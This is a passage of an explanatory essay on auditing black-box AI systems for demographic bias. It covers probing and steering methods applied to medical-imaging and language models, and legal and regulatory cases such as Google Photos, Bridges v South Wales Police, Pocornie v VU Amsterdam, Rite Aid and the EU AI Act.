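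Glocker and colleagues argue that a probe must succeed if the model uses race, so a failed probe would be more informative than a successful one. That is reasonable for the final layer, but an earlier layer could use an attribute without leaving a trace, much as the lender's rule about odd and even application numbers does.

### Whether disease models use what they encode

Glocker and colleagues next examined what the disease models did with the information. They focused on two outputs, "no finding" and pleural effusion (a build-up of fluid around the lungs). For "no finding", a false positive means the model clears an X-ray that shows a problem.

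In the Boston collection, the false positive rate for "no finding" was 25% for Black patients and 19% for White patients. But the Black patients were younger on average, and more of them had clear X-rays. When the team resampled the test images to even out race, age and disease rates, the rates were 21% and 20%. Most of the gap therefore came from the mix of patients, though a hospital with the original mix would still see the larger gap.

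On the Stanford X-rays, the model missed 29% of pleural effusion cases in Black patients and 23% in White patients. The gap remained after resampling, when the figures were 28% and 22%.

To see whether race contributed to the predictions, the researchers trained a second model to predict disease, sex and race together. If race were useful for finding disease, this training might have improved diagnostic accuracy, but accuracy hardly changed. The researchers also plotted the directions, at right angles to one another, in which the second model's internal activity varied most. Sex mainly followed the first direction, disease the second, and race the third and fourth. These results are only weak evidence about how the first model represents race, because they come from a different model.

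Plots for the original disease model showed no obvious pattern by race, but statistical tests showed that pleural effusion scores differed between Black and White patients. Glocker and colleagues concluded that they had no strong evidence that the models used race, but warned that their methods could miss weak links.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays, varying the condition, the protected attribute, the training method and the settings. For each model, they measured how well a probe could read the attribute and how much error rates differed between groups.

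Models that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps, with a correlation of 0.82 for age and "no finding", 0.71 for race and pleural effusion, and 0.59 for sex and collapsed lung. The mix of patients cannot easily explain this pattern, because the models in each comparison were tested on the same images. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023) proposes this kind of correlation as a general test and applies it to chest X-rays and skin disease.

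A correlation across models still doesn't prove that they rely on race. The settings that made a network encode more about race may have changed other things that affected its errors. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a model can encode an attribute without using it, although they state flatly in their summary that medical models use demographic shortcuts.

Their attempts to correct the models provide somewhat better evidence. In one method, a second network learns to predict the protected attribute from the first network's internal activity, while the first adjusts its weights to make this harder. In ordinary models for detecting an enlarged heart, the false negative rates for patients aged 18 to 40 and 80 to 100 differed by 20 percentage points. This method and one other closed that gap while keeping overall accuracy similar. If removing information about age shrinks the gap, the model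 was probably using that information, or something closely tied to it.

### Corrections that fail at another hospital

The improvement in Boston often did not carry over to other hospitals. Yang and colleagues tested the models on five outside collections and compared each model's gap there with its gap in Boston. In five of the 16 combinations of condition and attribute, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In another three, the relationship between the two gaps was positive but weak.

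A model can also become less fair without any change to its weights. One model trained at Stanford wrongly cleared male and female patients there at the same rate. When the researchers tested it on the Boston X-rays, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 points for men.

Choosing the model with the smallest gap on its original data was therefore a poor strategy. Choosing the model that encoded the least about the protected attribute led to smaller gaps on outside data, on average. This is a practical reason to use probes, even if they can't prove that a model relies on the attribute. But only one of the five outside collections recorded race, so most of this evidence concerns age and sex. For "no finding", models with smaller gaps also tended to have probability estimates whose reliability differed more between groups.

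### Removing race from the internal activity

*Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether predictions depend on encoded race. Foundation models are large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular tasks. The study used 230,697 Boston X-rays and measured 24 patient characteristics, including race, sex, age and 20 medical conditions.

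Their method resembles Adler and colleagues' way of stripping race out of every input, but they applied it to the internal activity. Taking one characteristic at a time, they subtracted the part of the activity that a straight-line formula could predict from it, trained a new disease classifier on the remainder, and recorded how far its AUC fell. Averaged over six models and ten findings, the results included:

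| Characteristic removed | How well a probe read it (AUC) | Fall in AUC for finding disease |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

The probe predicted sex and race more accurately than heart failure, but removing information about heart failure from the model worsened its diagnoses far more. This makes medical sense because heart failure produces visible changes such as an enlarged heart. How closely a characteristic was associated with a finding explained about half the variation in how much the diagnoses worsened, and how strongly the model encoded the characteristic added almost nothing to that explanation.

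A small fall in performance shows that a classifier can do without race, but not quite that the original classifier ignored it, because the team trained a new classifier after each removal. The removal was also incomplete, since a more complex classifier could still identify race from the altered activity with an AUC of 0.91.

Kim and colleagues also found that removing race barely changed the AUC gap between the best- and worst-served racial groups, from 0.071 to 0.070. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because subtracting a group's average changes every score in that group by the same amount, and AUC within a group depends only on the order of the scores. The subtraction could therefore hardly affect AUC except through the retraining. Such a shift would show up in error rates at a fixed threshold, which Yang and colleagues compared in 2024.

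The three teams agree that chest X-ray models encode race and that a probe alone cannot show whether they use it. They disagree about whether encoding matters for fairness. Glocker's and Kim's teams found little sign that race drives the predictions, while Yang's team found larger fairness gaps in models that encode race more strongly. Some of the disagreement comes from their methods, since Yang's team retrained entire networks and Kim's edited only the final activity of frozen ones. Hospitals commonly use models that developers have retrained for a specific task, so the result from Kim's team may not apply to those models.

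### Skin disease

The protected attribute is visible in photographs of skin disease. *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022) introduced a set of images of varied skin tones, with diagnoses confirmed by laboratory tests. The models tested on these images did worse on dark skin. Further training on the images closed the gap, so the photographs of dark skin contained enough information for a better diagnosis. Dermatologists also did worse on dark skin, and because their judgements often serve as training labels, a model may learn their mistakes.

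In *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI and the expertise of physicians*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) generated versions of skin-lesion images that changed a classifier's answer, then asked dermatologists to name what was different. This reversed the usual counterfactual experiment, in which researchers decide in advance what to alter.

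The five classifiers relied partly on features that dermatologists use, such as the pattern of pigment in the lesion. They also relied on the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the image, which should not affect the diagnosis. Both could be related to skin tone, but colour balance also depends on the camera and the lighting, so the audit does not show that the classifiers relied on skin tone itself. This kind of audit can, however, reveal features nobody had thought to test.

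### Recent chest X-ray models

Newer medical models learn from X-rays paired with doctors' written reports, without a label for each disease. Yang and colleagues (2025) tested one called CheXzero against three radiologists on 666 Stanford X-rays. Its accuracy matched or exceeded theirs on three conditions, but its rate of missed disease varied more across demographic groups than theirs did.

The comparison by race uses very few patients. If the 666 X-rays had the same racial mix as the full Stanford collection, only about 36 were of Black patients, and only those with the disease count towards the miss rate. So few X-rays could not support the published p-values, which are as small as $10^{-206}$. These p-values probably come from comparing 1,000 random resamples of the same data, which greatly exaggerates the certainty.

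Larger tests also found gaps. On the Boston X-rays, CheXzero wrongly cleared women, Black patients and people aged 18 to 40 more often than other groups. The researchers looked at 48 findings in a Spanish collection. The share of missed cases differed by more than five percentage points between the sexes for 31 findings, and by more than 20 points between the youngest adults and the over-80s for 45 findings. Some of these figures are based on only a hundred or so cases.

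Newer models are not consistently fairer or less fair than older ones. CheXzero had smaller gaps than a conventional disease model on the Boston X-rays, but generally larger ones on the other collections. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2023) found that internal activity differed more by sex and race in one foundation model than in a model trained on the Stanford X-rays. Adding the patient's group to the question, as in "Does this female patient have pneumonia?", reduced CheXzero's gaps for some conditions but not others.

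In June 2026, Kim and colleagues reported that racial gaps remained in all nine models they tested, including CheXzero. The AUC for the best- and worst-served groups differed by 0.069 on average. However, each group's average AUC across all findings was nearly the same (0.752 to 0.767), so no group did consistently much worse. Small groups also made the gaps look larger. At a fixed threshold, false positive rates differed by 14 to 17 percentage points between age groups and between racial groups. They did not test models that reason in text before answering.

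### Steering a model along a direction

Removing race from the internal activity shows whether a model can do without it. An auditor can also push the activity towards one group or another and see whether the output moves. This is called activation steering. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, turned it into an audit method for language models:

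1. The auditor collects texts that suggest the attribute to different degrees, such as descriptions of people in masculine, feminine and neutral language.
2. The auditor records the model's internal activity for each text and calculates the direction that separates the two ends. This direction is the steering vector.
3. For each test case, such as a loan application with no sex stated, the auditor removes any existing activity along that direction and adds a chosen amount back.
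4. The rest of the model runs as usual, and the auditor records the output.
5. The auditor repeats this for a range of amounts and fits a line to the outputs. The slope measures how sensitive the model is to the attribute.

If $\mathbf{v}$ is the steering vector and $\mathbf{h}_0$ is the activity after the removal in step 3, the altered activity is

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h}_0 + \lambda\mathbf{v}$$

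where $\lambda$ runs from −1 (masculine, say) to 1 (feminine). In the two-number example, the direction for race is (1, −1). Moving one step along it adds 1 to the first number and subtracts 1 from the second, so a disease score of $h_1 + h_2$ does not change. If the disease score were $2h_1 + h_2$, the same step would raise it by 1. A probe would give the same result for both models, but steering distinguishes them.

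Cyberey and colleagues applied the method to simulated decisions about loans, criminal trials, university admissions and medical exam questions. They used small language models that anyone can download, some of them specialised in law, finance or medicine. For admissions and the medical questions, they found little bias in most models, both with steering and with ordinary input tests.

In the loan task, steering revealed a bias that the ordinary test had missed. Changing the stated sex on 1,000 applications shifted Llama 3.1's estimate of the chance of bad credit by only 0.7 percentage points on average. Steering gave a slope of 5.1 points, with men rated as the worse risks. The researchers then replaced the stated sex with first names. With names that belong almost entirely to one sex, the difference between men and women was 4.3 points, close to the steering result. With a wider range of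 names, it was 1.3 points or less.

The bias was therefore real, but an input test could find it only if the auditor thought to use strongly gendered names. Steering revealed it without that guess. The effect sizes from the two methods are not directly comparable, because a slope depends on the length of the steering vector, which the researchers set using their own sample texts.

The trial task is harder to interpret. Each model had to convict or acquit a defendant on the basis of a single quotation. The researchers varied race in four ways, and positive figures mean more convictions for Black defendants:

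| How race varied | Llama 3.1 | Ministral | Saul (legal model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input: dialect of the quotation | −1.4 | −0.3 | +2.9 |
| Input: race stated | −14.4 | −7.8 | −14.7 |
| Steering: vector from dialect texts | +3.2 | +6.6 | +19.7 |
| Steering: vector from texts about racial identity | +2.7 | +6.4 | +4.6 |

Cyberey and colleagues emphasise that the two steering vectors always show bias in the same direction, while the input tests do not. But for Saul, one vector gives a result four times as large as the other. The researchers think this is because the vectors came from different layers and had different scales. Steering also shows bias in the opposite direction from stating the defendant's race. Perhaps training against discrimination changes how models respond to an explicit mention of race but not to subtler cues. In that case, both results could be correct, and which one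 matters would depend on what a real case file contains.

The steering vector may also encode traits other than race. Texts in African American and mainstream English may differ in formality as well as dialect, so a vector calculated from them could make a defendant seem both more Black and less formal. The team checked for side effects in the loan task by measuring how much steering changed the influence of other inputs, such as credit history and length of employment, on the decision. Steering changed the influence of each of the five most important inputs by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, while adding names changed some by as much as 0.07. This suggests that steering has little side effect on the recorded inputs, but the check cannot detect whether the vector also changes a trait that was not recorded.

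The method also assumes that a single direction can represent race or sex. Cyberey and colleagues acknowledge that some concepts need several dimensions, and that their method does not show which input words caused the response. They tested steering only on text, so their results do not show how well it would work on an X-ray or face model.

Steering requires the ability to change a model's activity while it runs, which companies rarely give outsiders.

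## Individual failures, complaints and court cases

Most complaints about a black-box model start with one person and one result that looks wrong. Such a case can prove that the model made an error and that the error harmed someone. It rarely shows how often the error happens, to whom or why, because the developer or the organisation using the model holds the figures needed to find out.

### Google Photos and the missing gorillas

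In June 2015, the software developer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos, an app that sorts pictures by what they show, had labelled photographs of him and a friend, both of whom are Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised and stopped the app from applying the label to anything.

The photographs showed the error, but only Google could investigate the cause. A Google engineer, Yonatan Zunger, told Alciné that obscured faces and differences in contrast between skin tones could cause such mistakes, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, an archive of AI failures. He added that the software had previously tagged people of all races as dogs. Two former employees later said in The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023) that Google had trained the model on too few photographs of Black people and had asked too few employees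 to try the app before its release. Both explanations may be right, but an outsider would have needed the training data and test records to check them.

For the same article, reporters put 44 images of people, animals and objects into four photo apps and searched them. Google's app found cats and kangaroos, but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys. Apple's also missed most primates, and returned a result for "gorilla" only when the word appeared in the picture, as on a roll of Gorilla Tape. Both apps could find lemurs. Amazon's app returned a mixture of primates for "gorilla", and Microsoft's found no animals.

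Google confirmed that it had blocked the labels for monkeys and apes because their benefit did not outweigh the risk of harm. Margaret Mitchell, who joined Google after the incident and worked with the Photos team, supported removing the gorilla label, at least for a while. Few people need to search for gorillas, and labeling a person as one is a serious insult. But because the app can never output "gorilla", outsiders cannot query it to find out whether the underlying model still confuses Black people with apes.

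When the reporters showed a gorilla to Google Lens, a separate image-search tool, it did not name the animal but displayed photographs of other gorillas. This suggests that the model could recognise gorillas and that Google was suppressing the word. The result does not show how the model would classify photographs of people if Google lifted the block.

Google later had a similar problem with its Nest home-security camera, which mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing. A person familiar with the incident told The New York Times that Google fixed the fault before customers could use the product. If so, testing before release worked, but the public learned about the fault only because somebody told a reporter.

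### A thermometer labelled as a gun

In April 2020, the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch tested Google's commercial image-labelling service on pictures of hand-held thermometers. Kayser-Bril reports in *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results* that the service labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned person's hand "gun" and labelled a similar picture of a light-skinned person "electronic device".

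Those were two different photographs, so the angle, the background or the thermometer itself could have made the difference. AlgorithmWatch then laid a salmon-coloured patch over the skin in a single photograph of a dark-skinned hand, and the label changed from "gun" to "monocular". This crude counterfactual image ruled out everything the two versions had in common as the cause of the change.

The second pair shows that recolouring the hand changed the label in that photograph. It is much weaker evidence that the service tended to label objects in dark hands as guns. The patch may have changed the contrast or hidden the skin's texture as well as changing its tone. Kayser-Bril reports no control edit, such as a patch of the same colour on the background, so almost any alteration might have changed the label.

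A striking pair is also easy to find by searching. Suppose recolouring a hand changes the label in 4% of photographs for reasons unrelated to skin tone, and the darker version gets the more threatening label in half of those cases. Someone who tries 50 photographs will find at least one such pair with probability

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%$$

If skin colour had no effect on the label, people searching for examples would be just as likely to find a pair of photographs in which only the lighter hand was labelled "gun". A better test would recolour many hands, both from light to dark and from dark to light, and count how often each change produced "gun". If ten photographs changed label and the darker hand got "gun" in all ten, chance would be a poor explanation, because all ten would go the same way, in either direction, only about 0.2% of the time.

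Google corrected the service within three days. Its product director, Tracy Frey, called the result unacceptable and apologised, but said the company had found objects mislabelled as firearms across a range of skin tones and "no evidence of systemic bias related to skin tone". Agathe Balayn, a doctoral researcher at Delft University of Technology who tried several images herself, thought the example might show an inaccuracy but not a statistical bias. Kayser-Bril plausibly suspected that dark-skinned people appeared more often in violent scenes in the training data, but nobody outside Google could check this.

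Google did not need to know what had caused the error before it acted. The label was clearly wrong, since the object was a thermometer and not a gun, and anyone could reproduce the error by uploading the picture. The possible harm was also obvious. Deborah Raji, who had co-written *Actionable Auditing*, told Kayser-Bril that American schools, concert halls and supermarkets used weapon-recognition tools that could easily have the same biases. She said engineers then learned of such faults mainly through complaints from outside.

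The correction raised the confidence level required before the service would report a firearm. Like a higher match threshold in face recognition, this reduces false alarms for everyone but misses more real guns, and it does not remove any difference in the underlying scores. AlgorithmWatch concluded in a later article, *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, that Google had yet to deal with the root cause. A company can therefore change a particular output in response to a public example without anyone outside learning whether the model has improved.

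### Bridges and the duty to check

Courts face the same lack of information, but they have to decide which side bears the consequences. In 2017 and 2018, South Wales Police tested live face recognition in Cardiff using NeoFace Watch, software from the Japanese company NEC. Edward Bridges took the force to court over the cameras. The Court of Appeal ruled in his favour and gave its reasons in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors* (2020).

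Bridges relied on the public sector equality duty, which requires British public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. He argued that the force had never found out whether its NeoFace Watch software made more mistakes on women and people from ethnic minorities. He did not claim that the software was biased, which he had no means of proving.

The lower court had rejected this argument because there was no firm evidence that the software discriminated. The appeal judges replied that this had the order backwards, because the duty exists to make public bodies look for such evidence. A body that lacks the information it needs must take reasonable steps to get it.

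Bridges's expert witness, the computer scientist Anil Jain, said he could not tell whether the software was biased without knowing what faces NEC had trained it on. A manager from the NEC group answered that the training set contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities, but that its exact make-up was commercially sensitive. The judges accepted that NEC's secrecy might be understandable, but held that it did not release the force from its duty, which a public body cannot delegate to a supplier.

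A police officer had looked for bias in the 290 alerts that the system gave over about a year:

| | Alerts | Correct | False | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 188 | 64 | 124 | 66% |
| Women | 102 | 18 | 84 | 82% |

Many of the false alerts for women involved two people on the watchlist whose faces resembled those of many other people. The officer also classed 98.5% of the people who triggered false alerts as "white north European" and concluded that he had seen no bias.

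The judges pointed out that he did not know who had walked past the cameras without triggering an alert. The system had deleted those people's data almost immediately to protect their privacy, so he could not calculate a false positive rate. Without that rate, the false alerts are compatible with bias in either direction. About three of the 208 false alerts involved people the officer did not class as white north European. Suppose 100,000 people passed the cameras. If 10% of them belonged to this smaller group, the group's false positive rate was 3 in 10,000, compared with about 23 in 10,000 for the others. If only 0.5% did, its rate was 60 in 10,000, about three times that of the others.

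The force's lawyer argued that it could not obtain the missing figures without giving up the privacy safeguard. That was true of passers-by, but the force could have recruited volunteers and counted how often the system misidentified them. The National Physical Laboratory later tested live cameras this way. Such a test needs no training data. It would have been more useful than NEC's description of the training set, because training on equal numbers of men and women does not guarantee equal error rates.

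The force also argued that an officer checked every alert before anyone acted on it. The judges did not think this was enough, partly because people also misidentify faces, and partly because checking alerts does not show whether the software is biased.

In *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020) welcomed the decision as guidance on whether the government or the person affected must test an algorithm for discrimination. Under the decision, a public body is responsible for checking for discrimination even if the vendor keeps details of its system secret. A police force that cannot get an answer from the vendor has to run its own test or risk breaking the law.

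But the duty does not bind private companies that perform no public function, and it governs only how a public body reaches a decision. A police force that tests its software, finds a disparity and considers it seriously can still choose how much weight to give the disparity. The judgment did not decide whether NeoFace Watch was biased.

### When secrecy shifts the burden of proof

An older European case concerned how to prove discrimination by a system nobody can inspect. The Danish company Danfoss paid its workers individual supplements, partly for mobility, training and length of service. The headnote in ICLR's law report *Handels-og Kontorfunktionærernes Forbund i Danmark v Dansk Arbejdsgiverforening* (1991) indicates that the employees did not know how the company applied these criteria. A union acting for two women showed that men in their pay grades earned more on average, but it could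 not show why.

In October 1989, in a case brought by a Danish union, the European Court of Justice ruled that an employer must prove its pay system does not discriminate if the system totally lacks transparency and a woman shows that women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees. The court reasoned that workers would otherwise have no effective protection, according to a summary by the Czech government's office (Úřad vlády ČR), *Handels- og Kontorfunktionaerernes Forbund i Danmark v Dansk Arbejdsgiverforening for Danfoss*.

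The court then considered how the employer could justify its criteria. If "mobility" meant willingness to work varying hours in varying places, it would disadvantage women with family duties, and the employer would have to show that it mattered for the particular job. The same applied to training. Length of service needed no special justification, because experience generally makes people better at their work. But if "mobility" meant the quality of someone's work and women systematically scored lower, the employer could not justify it at all. The court found it inconceivable that women's work was generally worse, so the employer must have been misapplying the criterion.

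People rejected by a black-box model are in much the same position as the Danfoss workers, because they know the result but not the criteria. Under the rule, they don't have to prove that the model relies on sex, but they must still show a disparity across many people. A single job applicant has no list of the other applicants and their results, so the rule is more useful to a union, a regulator or a campaign group than to someone acting alone.

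Under EU equality law on race and sex, claimants must first establish facts from which a court can presume discrimination, and the other side must then prove there was none. Robin Pocornie's complaint against a Dutch university tested how this rule applies when the opaque system is a face detector.

### Robin Pocornie's exams

Pocornie was studying for a master's degree at VU Amsterdam during the pandemic, when students sat exams at home. The university monitored them with Proctorio, software that used the webcam to check that a face was present. Pocornie, who is Black, repeatedly received messages such as "face not found" or "room too dark", and the software sometimes shut her out in the middle of an exam. She said it recognised her only when she shone an extra light on her face.

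She complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, a state-funded body that rules on discrimination complaints. Its decisions resemble court judgments but are only advisory, as *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (2025) explains.

In December 2022, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found enough evidence to presume discrimination. According to its press release, *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022), both sides agreed that Proctorio's software had caused Pocornie trouble on several occasions, and research showed that face detection generally worked less well on darker skin. The institute allowed her to rely on this general evidence because she had no effective way to examine the software.

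The university's reply did not overcome the presumption of discrimination. Proctorio's maker cited a study by an outside firm that found no sign of discrimination, but the study was secret. The university's own login data did not allow an adequate comparison between Pocornie and other students. The institute gave the university ten weeks to produce better evidence. This case was the first in which anyone had persuaded the institute to presume that an algorithm had discriminated.

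In October 2023, the institute rejected her claim about the software. NL Times' *Anti-cheating software was not biased against VU student's skin color* (2023) reports that the university had by then shown that she had no more login problems than other students. The institute attributed her login problems to an unstable internet connection and her glasses. It added that Proctorio or similar software could well discriminate in another situation.

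The login figures are relevant, but they may not reflect the problem Pocornie complained about. If a student has to find a lamp before the software detects her face, the log may still show a normal login. Pocornie's glasses could also have caused trouble only in combination with dark skin and weak light. A more direct test would have compared how often Proctorio detected the faces of Pocornie and several lighter-skinned students, with and without glasses, using the same webcam and lighting.

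Critics also disputed the university's statistics. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital-rights group, notes in its *Monthly update on human rights tech november 2023* (2023) that one of the university's own professors wrote the report on them. The group analysed the report at the request of the Racism and Technology Center and argued that it did not prove the software free of discrimination. The group also regretted that the institute had looked only at Pocornie's case and not at how the software worked for students in general. But her complaint was that the university had discriminated against her, which gave the institute a legal basis for this narrow approach. Even if the software did worse on dark skin on average, she could have had no more trouble than other students.

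The institute did not blame the university for failing to test Proctorio in advance. *VU didn't discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint*, an article in the university's newspaper, Ad Valvas, reports that the institute accepted that the university had relied on the supplier's information under the pressure of the pandemic. The British judges did not excuse South Wales Police for relying on NEC's assurances, but they were applying a duty to investigate, while the Dutch institute was deciding whether discrimination had occurred.

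Pocornie did win on another point. VU Amsterdam had taken seven months to deal with her complaint, and the institute attributed the delay to racial discrimination. The university apologised in *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), but described the finding only as a failure to handle the complaint carefully enough.

In 2025, the same institute upheld a complaint by two campaign groups, Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, about a much more complicated system. It ruled that Meta discriminated indirectly by sex in how it showed job advertisements to Facebook users in the Netherlands (Prakken d'Oliveira, *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in*). The groups had an advantage over Pocornie because anyone who buys an advertisement on Facebook can see how many men and women it reached, so they could measure a disparity without knowing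 anything about the algorithm.

### The right to an explanation

European data protection law gives people another way to learn about a decision. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated their credit too poor. The customer asked how the assessment worked, and an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained it properly. The customer then went to a second Austrian court to enforce that ruling, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what a proper explanation would contain.

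The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that a company that assesses a customer's credit automatically must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because the customer could not understand it. The court suggested that a company might instead tell customers how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different.

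That suggestion amounts to a counterfactual test for one person. If the company had to report what the score would have been with a different sex or nationality, it would reveal whether the model relied on that attribute in this case. But the explanation covers only the data the company used. If the model used postcode but not race, the explanation would mention the postcode, and the customer would need other people's results to find out whether it acted as a proxy for race. For a face system, an explanation that it used a photograph would be true but almost useless.

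Companies often refuse such requests by citing trade secrets. The court ruled that a company must give the information it claims is secret to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National laws cannot impose a general rule denying access whenever a trade secret is at stake. *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a summary by the German lawyer Helbing, notes that the ruling creates no general obligation to disclose the algorithm. But the ruling does let someone outside the company examine the material, which NEC's refusal had prevented in *Bridges*.

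### Wrongful arrests in the United States

By June 2026, 15 people in the United States were known to have been wrongfully arrested because of false face recognition matches, according to *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* (2026), a statement by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). One of them was Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber, whom the ACLU represents.

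Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, obtained a warrant for Dillon after a search wrongly matched him to a suspect at a restaurant. According to the ACLU's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach*, police left out of their application that the suspect was a "regular" at the restaurant, that Dillon lived five hours away and had told them he had never been to the city, and that a search of licence-plate records had not placed his car anywhere near it. Prosecutors dropped the case weeks after his arrest, but he said it took nearly a year to clear his record, Good Morning America reported.

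In three earlier cases, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, Michael Oliver and Porcha Woodruff after false facial recognition matches. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* lists later arrests in Nevada, Arizona, New York and Florida, and the arrest of Angela Lipps in Tennessee on a North Dakota warrant.

In the three Detroit cases, police had both a facial recognition match and a witness who picked the matched person from a photo line-up, according to the ACLU of Minnesota. The witness's choice depends heavily on the match. The software searches a large database for the face most like the suspect's, and police then show a witness that face with five "filler" photographs of people who probably look less like the suspect. A witness who remembered nothing and guessed would pick the wrongly matched person one time in six. A witness with a rough but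 accurate memory may pick that person much more often, because the software has already selected a lookalike.

Williams, Oliver and Woodruff are Black, and NIST found higher false positive rates for Black people in many algorithms. It is tempting to connect the two, but the number of wrongful arrests in a group depends on police as well as software:

$$\text{wrongful arrests}_g = \text{searches}_g \times P_g(\text{false candidate}) \times P_g(\text{arrest} \mid \text{false candidate})$$

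The number of wrongful arrests in group *g* is the product of three terms: how many searches police run for suspects from that group, how often a search returns an innocent person, and how often police then arrest that person. If each term were twice as high for one group as for another, that group would have eight times as many wrongful arrests, but the software would account for only one of the three doublings. A list of known arrests is not enough to estimate any of the terms. The software's contribution also depends on who is in the database.

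The count of fifteen is also a minimum, because it leaves out anyone who never learned that police had used face recognition. There is no reliable total of searches to compare it with. The arrests are well documented, though the ACLU has an interest in publicising them. They are strong evidence that human review can fail, but they help little in estimating how much more often the software misidentifies one group than another.

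Lawsuits have changed police practice without resolving that question. Detroit settled with Williams in 2024 and agreed that officers would no longer arrest people based solely on a face match or on a line-up that followed directly from one. This change did not require anyone to examine the algorithm.

### The case against Rite Aid

In December 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, brought a case accusing the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using face recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. Staff followed customers, searched them or ordered them to leave because of false matches. One of the customers they searched was an 11-year-old girl.

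The FTC alleged that Rite Aid did not test the system's accuracy before using it, added blurred images to its watchlist and did not track false positives. One watchlist entry produced more than 900 alerts in five days at over 130 stores across the country, too many and too far apart for one person to have caused them all. The agency also said false positives were more likely in stores in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods than in mostly white ones.

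Comparing neighbourhoods is a rough way to measure a disparity between people. Stores in different areas may have had different cameras, lighting or watchlists, and a store in a mostly Black neighbourhood also has white customers. The FTC did not need a more precise figure because it accused Rite Aid of an unfair practice, not of discrimination under civil rights law. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Failing to test a system used to identify suspected thieves could meet that standard whatever the cause of the system's errors.

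Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using face recognition for security, and to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms built from them. It disputed the allegations and said it had ended the programme years earlier. Because the case ended in a settlement, no court ruled on whether the system was biased. Unlike Pocornie and Bridges, the FTC could demand internal records.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

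In both *Bridges* and the Rite Aid case, an organisation was faulted for not testing its system. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires all developers of "high-risk" systems to test them for bias. These include systems that screen job applicants, assess people's credit, identify people remotely by their faces or watch students for cheating during exams. A product like Proctorio would therefore be covered.

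Developers must examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and take suitable measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used. Where appropriate, the instructions must state how well the system performs on particular groups, which would require something like testing it separately on each group. Regulators can demand the documentation and the training data and, under stricter conditions, the source code. The Act does not set a maximum disparity, so a developer can comply and still sell a system with unequal error rates.

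Testing for racial bias usually requires knowing people's race, and European data protection law heavily restricts the use of such data. The EU AI Act therefore lets developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, including ethnicity, health and religion, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not work. They must also limit access, not share the data with other organisations, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Sex and age do not count as sensitive data, so developers can test for bias by sex or age under the ordinary rules.

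These duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, saying the technical standards were not ready, and negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to one in May 2026. The agreed dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have separate safety rules, such as medical devices. The Commission also proposed letting developers of other AI systems, and organisations that use them, process sensitive data to look for bias.

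### The retreat from disparate impact in the United States

By contrast, President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to stop prioritizing enforcement of disparate-impact rules, the American counterpart of rules on indirect discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints against employers, decided to close its pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of September 2025.

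In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive its funding, which include many police forces. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2001 that private individuals could not sue under such rules, so enforcement depended on the government. The department extended the same policy to hiring in a 2026 opinion on employment guidelines, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau extended it to credit in its rule on lending.

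Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and an executive order cannot repeal a statute, so workers can still sue an employer whose hiring software rejects one group much more often without a good business reason. Several states have their own versions of the rule. But workers who sue without an agency's help usually have to persuade a judge that their claim is plausible before they can demand the employer's data, and that data may be the only proof of a disparity.
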